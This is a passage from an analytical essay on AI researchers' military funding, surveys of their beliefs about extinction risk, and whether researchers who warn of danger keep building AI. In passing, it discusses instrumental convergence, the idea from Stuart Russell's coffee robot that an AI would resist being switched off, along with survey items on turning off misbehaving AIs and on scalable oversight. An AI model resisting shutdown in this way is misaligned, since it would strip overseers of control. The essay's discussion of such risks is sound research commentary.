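The evidence is better for the first step in Kuipers's story, in which a military example is added to the same research. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied 7,187 documents from calls for research proposals that the Pentagon issued between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search and group the documents, then read a selection closely.

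The Pentagon's budget separates basic research, which is done to gain knowledge with no particular product in mind, from applied research. Many researchers also treat this as a moral distinction. On this view, someone who studies how animals learn is not working on weapons, even if the Navy pays for the study. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", because they can consider their work unconnected to war while the terms of their grants steer it towards war.

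Applicants can work out from some military funding calls what kind of example to put in a proposal, without a programme officer having to ask. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship asked for ambitious "blue sky" research and quoted the Pentagon's definition of basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but it also required the research to relate to long-term national security needs. The programme also aimed to train students for the defence workforce. In a call to historically black colleges and universities, the Army Research Office suggested that work on laser sensing could help artillery find its targets. Another call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

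Universities make similar distinctions. Carnegie Mellon, where Nourbakhsh works, gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon. Its computer science school has debated the ethics of this money and distinguished weapons research from other military research. According to Widder and colleagues, the non-weapons research included an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher, because the university itself had not put any weapons on it.

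Researchers also influence what the military asks for. In 2017 and 2018, Pentagon officials complained in calls for proposals about the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several calls ruled it out. Within a few years officials were treating its spread as inevitable, although they still listed many of the same faults. In one set of calls for social science, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of a then-fashionable algorithm. Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment". If officials often ask for what researchers already want to do, the money may attract people without changing their work much.

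The military purpose of some funding calls became stronger over time. In 2016 the neuroscience part of the Vannevar Bush call included research on connecting brains to machines to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, this connection was meant to integrate soldiers with AI systems. A neuroscientist who applied under both versions would have had reason to shift their work from medicine towards combat, though Widder and colleagues did not check whether anyone did.

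Their evidence shows what officials wanted, and only indirectly what researchers thought or did. They didn't interview applicants or examine the funded research, and they chose passages to open lines of inquiry rather than to represent the whole collection. They also openly criticise American militarism. But Gururaja acknowledges that military money partly supports his own work, though not this paper, so accepting such money doesn't always prevent people from criticising it.

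The internet and satellite navigation both grew out of work the Pentagon paid for, and defenders of basic research can cite them as examples of how knowledge has many uses. This is a good reason to value such research, but it doesn't show that a particular project is unrelated to weapons, especially if the researcher promised in the proposal that it would be relevant to them.

### Maven and the engineers

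Engineers at technology companies have argued about military work more publicly than university researchers have. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to develop software that detects and classifies objects in images, and Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying the company "should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and would not support the use of AI in weapons.

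Maven continued after the protest ended Google's work on it. Widder and colleagues note that it is now a central project for Palantir, a company that embraces military work. This supports the replaceability argument for the software. But the protest also made other researchers discuss where their money came from. In December 2019 three roboticists, Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan, wrote *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think About Where We Get Our Funding*, a column for a leading robotics magazine. It discussed Pentagon money alongside money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Wiener had hoped his letter would start such discussions.

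Newspapers took the protest as a sign of a rift between the Pentagon and the people who build AI. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, tested this with a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both phrases in the title come from respondents, the first giving a reason to work for the Pentagon and the second a reason not to. The researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas, and 160 replied. With a response rate of 4 per cent, the results could be badly skewed if people's views of the military affected whether they answered. Removing references to national security from some invitations made no discernible difference to the response rate.

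In a survey by Aiken and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents were positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. From a list of benefits, respondents most often chose interesting problems, followed by access to unique resources, which fits the idea of technical sweetness. But when asked to give the best reason for doing such work in their own words, about 65 per cent mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40 per cent mentioned research or funding. People may prefer to give a noble reason when they write their own answer, or the list may have reminded them of attractions they hadn't thought of.

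The most common objection was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work. Few people chose negative reactions from colleagues or low prestige as an objection. This suggests that colleagues' disapproval was not the main reason engineers avoided military projects, although people may not like to admit that it affects them.

The survey also included an experiment in which Aiken and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of five imaginary contracts their employer might bid for. In one, the Pentagon wanted help predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States. In another, it wanted augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Of the 21 people who read about disaster relief, 18 (86 per cent) were willing to work on the project, compared with 8 of the 19 (42 per cent) who read about the headsets. A rough calculation puts the true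 gap between about 17 and 70 percentage points, so the direction is reasonably clear. Willingness was also higher for the humanitarian work in two further groups, who read about similar projects with American allies.

The contracts were assigned at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering. The same group would accept one military project and refuse another, so whether AI engineers will work for the Pentagon depends on the project. The experiment may underestimate their objections to weapons, because a soldier wearing a headset still decides whether to shoot. An autonomous weapon, which many AI researchers oppose, might have led more people to refuse.

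Respondents who disliked a contract mostly planned to avoid it quietly. Very few said they would resign, threaten to resign or protest in public. Some also said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected their past decisions about where to work or which projects to join. This is the survey's most direct evidence of selection, and it suggests that selection is hard to see from outside. If team members with doubts about a military project ask for other assignments, the project will be left with people who are content to work on it, and there will be no record of dissent.

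People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive about them than people who had not. The work may have changed their minds, as Kuipers would expect, but the same pattern could arise if people who already liked military work were more likely to join. Suppose 100 engineers include 40 who like the idea of military work, 40 who are neutral and 20 who dislike it. Half of the first group and a quarter of the second join a Pentagon project, and nobody from the third does. Of the 30 who joined, 20 (67 per cent) are positive, compared with 20 of the other 70 (29 per cent), even though nobody has changed their mind. Aiken and colleagues would have needed to question the same people before and after they joined to separate the two effects.

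Military money may also have no effect on many people, because they don't know they are receiving it. Most respondents didn't usually know who funded their projects, and only 17 per cent said they always knew. An engineer at a large company can improve vehicle-recognition software without knowing that the Pentagon is one of the customers. She hasn't chosen whether to do military work, and the money can't have influenced her opinions through gratitude or fear of losing it.

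### Google's pledge and Anthropic's limits

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles its promises not to build weapons and not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on systems that support national security. The policy change doesn't show whether the opinions of Google's staff had also changed. Some of the people who protested in 2018 had left by then. Others may have changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine, or may still have objected but expected to lose.

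Anthropic already worked with the Pentagon when the two fell out in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported military uses of AI in general but argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

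Anthropic gave up government business and risked losing other customers who worked with the Pentagon, so its decision can't be explained by simply saying that military money buys compliance. But the company could expect to gain some respect from the public and from engineers it wanted to hire. Commercial interest and principle may both have favored this choice, and the decision alone can't show which mattered more to Amodei.

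Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic, signing an open letter that asked their employers to insist on the same two limits. They asked for less than Google employees had in their 2018 letter, which called for the company to stay out of the business of war altogether. Many people in the industry had apparently come to accept military contracts as normal and were now arguing about the terms. That fits the CSET experiment, in which willingness to do military work depended heavily on how it would be used. But the two letters came from different people at different companies, so they are weak evidence that any individual had become more comfortable with military work.

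Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal machines acting without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they received. If a later survey finds that OpenAI's remaining roboticists are comfortable with military contracts, that will be partly because she left.

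## What do researchers believe, and does belief follow knowledge or interest?

Caitlin Kalinowski publicly explained her resignation from OpenAI, but most researchers never comment publicly on the risks of their work. Anonymous surveys are the main way to find out what they think. These surveys also help test whether loyalty and fear of ridicule keep worried researchers quiet, and whether low concern reflects expert judgement.

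### Surveys before ChatGPT

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that highly capable machines would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. They had published a short version in 2014, two years before the AI100 panel told the public that AI was no imminent threat. The experts' answers were much gloomier than the panel's report, though the two are compatible, because the panel was discussing the near future and a "bad" outcome need not be a catastrophe.

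*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) describes two 2019 surveys of AI researchers, the first with 98 respondents and the second with 86. Only the first covered risk, because the second was about how to define AI. On a seven-point scale, 42 per cent agreed that the potential for an existential threat to humanity was "a relevant issue to consider" in AI research and development. Far more agreed that economic inequality (82 per cent) and oppression and discrimination (83 per cent) were relevant. Many connected discrimination with products already in use, such as software that compares pictures of suspects with police photographs.

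Some of the 42 per cent may not fear extinction, since somebody who puts the chance at one in a million could still call it relevant. Somebody who takes the danger seriously, on the other hand, might think it has nothing to do with most AI research. Krafft and colleagues recruited mainly through mailing lists, so the response rate is unknown. Of the 195 people who opened the link, 103 finished the survey. The gender and ethnic mix of the sample resembled estimates for the field, but people of the same gender and ethnicity can have very different opinions about AI.

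A larger survey from later the same year does have a response rate, of 17 per cent. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and received 524 replies. They offered a $250 gift card to one in ten of those who took part.

Of these researchers, 68 per cent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. Some of the increase may come from a change in how the surveys defined AI safety. The earlier definition covered research aimed mainly at reducing risk, and its examples included long-term existential risk. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends, which few engineers would oppose. The researchers also gave less importance than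 the American public did to making sure that AI systems share human values, so their support for more safety research does not necessarily mean that they fear a loss of control.

Most respondents (59 per cent) agreed that research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication. The question described this review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing. A researcher could support that and still object, as some at Google did, to a review by the company's lawyers.

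The strongest opinions were about weapons. When Zhang and colleagues asked about other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 58 per cent of respondents were strongly opposed, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools and 6 per cent for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in the media or online. People who say this in a questionnaire may not follow through, but the contrast with logistics fits the CSET survey, in which willingness also depended on the project. The Pentagon's social science programme, the Minerva Research Initiative, helped fund the study, so military money did not prevent an unflattering result. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in its military at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among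 the public.

### The extinction question

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest edition. The questions have stayed nearly the same, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the editions are easier to compare than most surveys of this kind.

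AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the method and results. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and removed people it had invited by mistake.

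AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The average answer was 18 per cent. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

The doubling of the median may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and a few changed answers can move the median from one round number to the next. If just two in every hundred people had answered 5 per cent instead of 10, the combined median would have fallen below 10. AI Impacts also surveyed different people each time, so newcomers to the field may account for some of the change.

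The survey question covers human extinction and also futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. A researcher who thinks that machines will run everything while people live on comfortably might answer 30 per cent without expecting anyone to die. Even careful people misquote the result as the chance of extinction alone. Aaron Scher of MIRI, for example, told TVW that the median researcher saw something like a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all".

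The answers also depend on the wording. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a paper on the 2023 edition, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. Wording affected forecasts of when machines would overtake people even more. In the latest edition, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, since machines that do every task better should also be able to do every job. People whose answers differ this much probably don't have a firm number in mind, and the same may be true of extinction. It is safer to conclude that many researchers don't consider the chance negligible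 than to treat 10 per cent as a measurement.

Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of respondents felt substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information over the next thirty years, and 77 per cent about the manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. These results don't conflict, because a researcher can think there is some chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

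The risk also didn't turn most respondents against rapid progress. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17 per cent gave a 10 per cent chance or more of disaster and still didn't prefer a slowdown. They may think the benefits are worth the risk or that a slower pace wouldn't reduce it, and some may not take their own estimates very seriously. However, 72 per cent wanted more or much more research on AI safety.

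### The people who don't answer

Most of the people invited to each of the two large email surveys did not reply, so non-response bias could be severe. If a share *r* of those invited reply, and a share *p* of those who reply agree with a statement, then the true share who agree among everyone invited lies between *rp*, if none of the non-respondents agree, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do.

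In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 524 of the 3,030 researchers invited replied (*r* = 0.173), and 68 per cent of those who replied wanted AI safety to have a higher priority (*p* = 0.68). If none of the 82.7 per cent who didn't reply agreed, the share of all invited researchers who held this view would be 0.173 × 0.68, or about 11.8 per cent. If all of them agreed, it would be 94.5 per cent. The survey alone is therefore consistent with anything from a small minority to nearly all of the invited researchers wanting more priority for safety.

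Neither extreme is likely. The majority would disappear only if fewer than about 46 per cent of the people who didn't answer agree, which would put them 22 points below the people who did. That is possible if the subject attracted people who already cared about it, but it would be a big difference. For the extinction question, where the latest result was 51 per cent, a very small difference would turn the majority into a minority.

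Survey researchers can compare respondents with nonrespondents on facts they can look up. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had somewhat fewer publications and citations than nonrespondents and were more likely to work at universities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded to the 2023 AI Impacts survey at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring, but two professors of the same age with the same number of citations may disagree completely about the risk of extinction. People also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to the subject, as Margaret Mitchell did when she declined extra work from strangers.

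Some researchers never get an invitation to the survey. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the conferences and journals it draws on. A company that restricts publication therefore makes its researchers harder to survey, and their opinions would be the most useful for testing how working for such a company affects what researchers believe.

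### Private worry and public tone

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the start of his post, which says that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If Coxon is right, they are downplaying the danger in public. But he named nobody in that passage, and people who share his fear may have been more willing to confide in him than people who thought it silly.

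Other researchers were already open about their opinions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent, a figure he considers absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about half. Palisade Research, which made the films, acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

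Hubinger and Nanda publicly gave numbers close to the median of the anonymous answers that conference authors gave in December 2024. Hubinger's forecast is more alarming, though, because it covered only extinction and only the next decade. Sceptics such as Andrew Ng made the public statements that contrast most with the survey. Ng was calling fear of extinction more science fiction than science that same month, while about half of the surveyed researchers evidently thought the chance was at least 10 per cent.

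This contrast doesn't show that worried researchers were keeping quiet. Ng may belong to the less worried half. Somebody who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster might also say nothing publicly because they have nothing useful to add, or because reporters never call. A survey could test for pluralistic ignorance directly by asking respondents to guess what their colleagues answered. If half give a chance of at least 10 per cent but the typical guess is that a fifth do, researchers are underestimating how many others share their worry.

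Two small polls from late 2026 suggest that disagreement continued after the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, almost 40 per cent of whom wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 per cent expected it to be bad. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called it low, and some said nobody knows enough to give an estimate, a view that an average of the percentages would leave out.

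### Field's survey

Most surveys record what researchers believe but not what they know about the arguments. Severin Field (2025) measured both in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, along with doctoral students, some personal contacts and AI safety researchers who had completed a fellowship in Cambridge. About one in ten (111) replied. Of the respondents who gave their occupation, two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked in AI safety. The fellowship paid for the study, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from it.

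Field asked participants how far they agreed with nine statements based on objections AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both.

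A participant can reasonably agree with both statements. A civil engineer may think the public exaggerates the danger of bridges collapsing and still expect every colleague to worry about it at work. One statement is about a professional duty and the other is about how people discuss the danger, so neither measures how likely participants think a catastrophe is. Campaigners and sceptics could quote the same participants as evidence of alarm (the 77 per cent) or of calm (the 43 per cent).

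The safety researchers differed sharply from the other groups. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. On the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", they averaged 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. The groups were closer on whether technical researchers should be concerned, with averages of 4.71 for safety researchers, 3.95 for academics and 3.71 for people in industry.

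These averages come from very few people. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which is what seven respondents would produce, and the industry averages fit fourteen people. A rough calculation with those numbers shows that the gap between safety researchers and academics over whether the risks are overstated is too large to be due to chance. But seven people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent AI safety researchers in general. The gap of 0.3 points between academics and people in industry could easily be due to chance.

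### Three readings of familiarity

Field also asked how well participants knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Stuart Russell's coffee robot. Of all participants, 63 per cent had at most heard of it, and 21 per cent said they knew at least a fair amount about it.

The more familiar people were with the term, the less likely they were to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity can therefore account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation). The contrast was bigger for scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15 per cent thought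 people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, for example, a researcher who assumes that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off would become more worried after learning from the coffee robot that it does. David Krueger also complained that researchers often didn't know the arguments for extinction risk.

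Worry could also come first and lead people to read about AI safety. Somebody alarmed by a conversation with a chatbot might look up the subject and learn what instrumental convergence means, while a colleague who finds it silly might never do so. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are more likely than others to be Catholic, but many learned the word because they were already Catholic. Knowing AI safety terms can likewise be a sign of an earlier interest in the subject.

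A third possibility is that safety researchers' work explains both their knowledge and their concern. They have to know these terms, and their grants and positions depend on the danger being worth studying. They may have become more worried because their careers reward it, or they may have chosen the career because they were worried. In either case, a survey that includes them will show a link between familiarity and concern, even if reading about the risks has changed no one's mind.

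The seven safety researchers could account for the whole correlation. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and the others averaged 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across all participants, the actual gap between the groups over whether the risks are overstated would produce a correlation of about −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference within either group. These familiarity averages are guesses. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would be a simple way to check whether they explain it.

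Field used his survey to test whether learning changes minds. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages and asked about the same statements before and after the reading. One passage was by Russell, one was a general warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects.

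This result is weak evidence against the idea. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. Reading an extract for five minutes is also very different from studying the subject for a year. Participants who had already heard the arguments may have had no reason to change their minds again.

Participants who knew more about machine learning were slightly less concerned. The most worried were somewhat less familiar than the rest with terms such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. This is weak evidence that low concern reflects expert judgement, about as weak as the other correlation is for Field's explanation. Safety researchers spend less of their time on this kind of statistics, so the pattern may again reflect people's jobs.

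### Belief by employer

Field compared people by type of workplace, as did Zhang and colleagues, who found no significant difference between academics and people in industry over how openly researchers should share their work. Opinions of military projects were also broadly similar across workplaces. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), people in the AI industry were more permissive than others about what AI companies should be allowed to do. This is consistent with self-interest, but people who already approve of AI companies are also more likely to join one.

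The clearest difference between employers comes from interviews in which academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

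The company researchers were the less sceptical group, the opposite of what we would expect if people with a stake in AI simply played down its dangers. Critics of the industry could reply that AI companies want investors to expect explosive growth. The company researchers may also have known more, because they had seen systems that the public hadn't. Or people who expected explosive growth may have been more eager to work at AI companies. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations. One of the interviewers, Krueger, was also already known for his warnings about extinction.

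None of this work shows whether researchers' beliefs about extinction differ according to who funds them. A researcher's employer is only a rough guide to who funds them, because a university professor may depend on a grant from a technology company, the Pentagon or a philanthropist worried about AI. In her filmed interview, Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. That is a sensible rule, but to apply it to other researchers, viewers would need to know who funds them and how much difference the funding makes.

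### Separating knowledge from interest

A better survey would draw its sample from a list that includes company staff who don't publish. The organisers could look up each person's employer and take funders' names from the acknowledgements in their papers, since the CSET survey found that many AI professionals don't know who funds their projects. They would ask about extinction and loss of control separately, and let people answer that nobody knows.

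To reduce non-response, the organisers could randomly choose 300 of the people who hadn't replied, telephone them and pay them for their time. If 225 of them answered and the initial response rate was 17 per cent, the range of possible results would shrink from 83 percentage points to about 21, apart from sampling error. Sending another 10,000 emails would tell readers far less, because most people would ignore them.

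Company staff might be afraid to answer honestly, even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment would protect them. Half of the respondents would see four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper this year", and report only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I think there is at least a one in ten chance that AI will cause human extinction". If the average count was 2.1 in the first half and 2.6 in the second, about 50 per cent of people would hold that belief, and nobody could tell who they were. A separate random group would say whether they agreed with the fifth statement, for publication under their names. If only 30 per cent of that group agreed, many people would be hiding their concern. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the 50 per cent estimate would be about 9 points.

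Testing whether money influences beliefs requires comparing people who are alike except for their funding. Suppose a foundation ranks 400 applicants for AI safety grants and can fund 200. The applicants just above and just below the cut-off are probably very similar, so the foundation could compare their beliefs two years later. If those who got grants had become more worried than those who didn't, the grant had some effect. But that effect might come from what they learned while working on safety rather than from the money.

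The organisers would therefore also need to offer the education without the prospect of a job. They could take several hundred machine-learning researchers with no connection to AI safety and pay a random half to spend a month studying the best arguments on both sides, with a test at the end. If those researchers were more worried than the other half a year later, learning had changed their minds. If they were less worried, that would be a good reason to trust the experts who say that the danger looks smaller to people who know more about it.

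## Do researchers who warn of danger act on the warning?

Some researchers told AI Impacts they saw a substantial chance of catastrophe, but there is no sign that many of them have stopped working on AI. Critics think this suggests the warnings are self-promotion, but a person can sincerely fear a technology and still have reasons to build it. Several well-known researchers have explained theirs. What researchers have given up, and whether they did so before or after something went wrong, is the best clue to how seriously they mean their warnings.

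### Reasons to keep building

In *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker article, Raffi Khatchadourian describes Geoffrey Hinton telling Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The answer echoes Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet work, which Hinton used to paraphrase when people asked how he could work on something dangerous. He didn't downplay the danger, but he thought human-level AI was decades away, so he could enjoy the discoveries while the harm was still remote.

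By the time Hinton left Google in May 2023, he had come to think the danger was much closer than he had once believed. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He was 75 and had already made his discoveries, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger colleague would have. He left because he had changed his mind about how capable the systems were, not because an accident or rule forced him to.

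Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a careful laboratory is better than a careless one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he joined the field in 2014 because of what AI could do for medicine, and soon wondered whether he should work in it at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company could reduce the risk from everyone's models by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". For instance, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

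Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. He adds that even the best current practices are far from adequate. Judging whether the trade is worthwhile would require knowing how fast and how carefully the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

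Others stay close to the companies in the hope of influencing them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sits on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. A director can ask for test results and vote on what the company does. But boards meet in private, so outsiders can't tell whether a director has prevented an accident or only lent the company his reputation.

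Some people who stay may not feel they need a reason. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, says many people at OpenAI haven't fully taken in what is at stake for civilisation. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thinks people at Anthropic do understand the risks but believe that if they don't build the technology first, someone less careful will.

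### What one resignation changes

A hypothetical example shows why the replaceability argument persuades people. Suppose an engineer adds 1 per cent to the pace at which her laboratory improves its models, and the laboratory can replace 90 per cent of her contribution by hiring someone or sharing out her work. If she leaves, she gives up her salary and shares, and the laboratory slows by 1% × (1 − 0.9), or 0.1 per cent, a delay of about nine hours over a year.

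If twenty such engineers leave in the same week, the laboratory can't find twenty equally good people at once, and the remaining staff are already busy, so it makes up for only half of the lost work. It slows by 20 × 1% × 0.5, or 10 per cent, which is a hundred times the effect of one engineer leaving alone and adds about forty days to a year's work.

A worried engineer can reasonably think that resigning alone would achieve almost nothing, but acting with many others would matter. She might well then keep her job and sign an appeal for collective action. Someone who only wanted to keep a good job and feel better about it might do the same.

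A researcher who builds AI only because others would do it anyway should want everyone to stop, if that were possible. Leo Gao of OpenAI comes close to this position in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026. He writes that no one is willing to stop unilaterally and that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Amodei, on the other hand, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries about authoritarian states getting ahead, but he also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. Zvi would like him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everybody.

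The argument also weakens the case for staying to have influence. If a replacement would do 90 per cent of an engineer's technical work, the replacement might also raise most of the same objections in meetings. She needs a reason to think she is harder to replace as a critic than as an engineer. She may have one, since a laboratory that hires for technical skill won't necessarily get someone who objects. The calculation also leaves out any effect on people outside the laboratory, such as the colleagues Norbert Wiener hoped to influence.

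### The letters of 2023 and a withdrawn promise

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but none of the leading laboratories made one. Most of the academics who signed it weren't training powerful systems, so they had nothing to stop. Elon Musk also signed, and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Hinton didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he still worked at Google, so he did not sign. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May, after he had left. That statement committed nobody to anything, which made it easy for the heads of competing companies to sign. Both texts followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 rather than an accident or a new rule.

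Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about the experiments, but his plan for 2026 also requires positions for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, legal ways for competitors to agree on limits, and checks on whether other countries comply. People could have started on all of these in 2023, with or without a pause.

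Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

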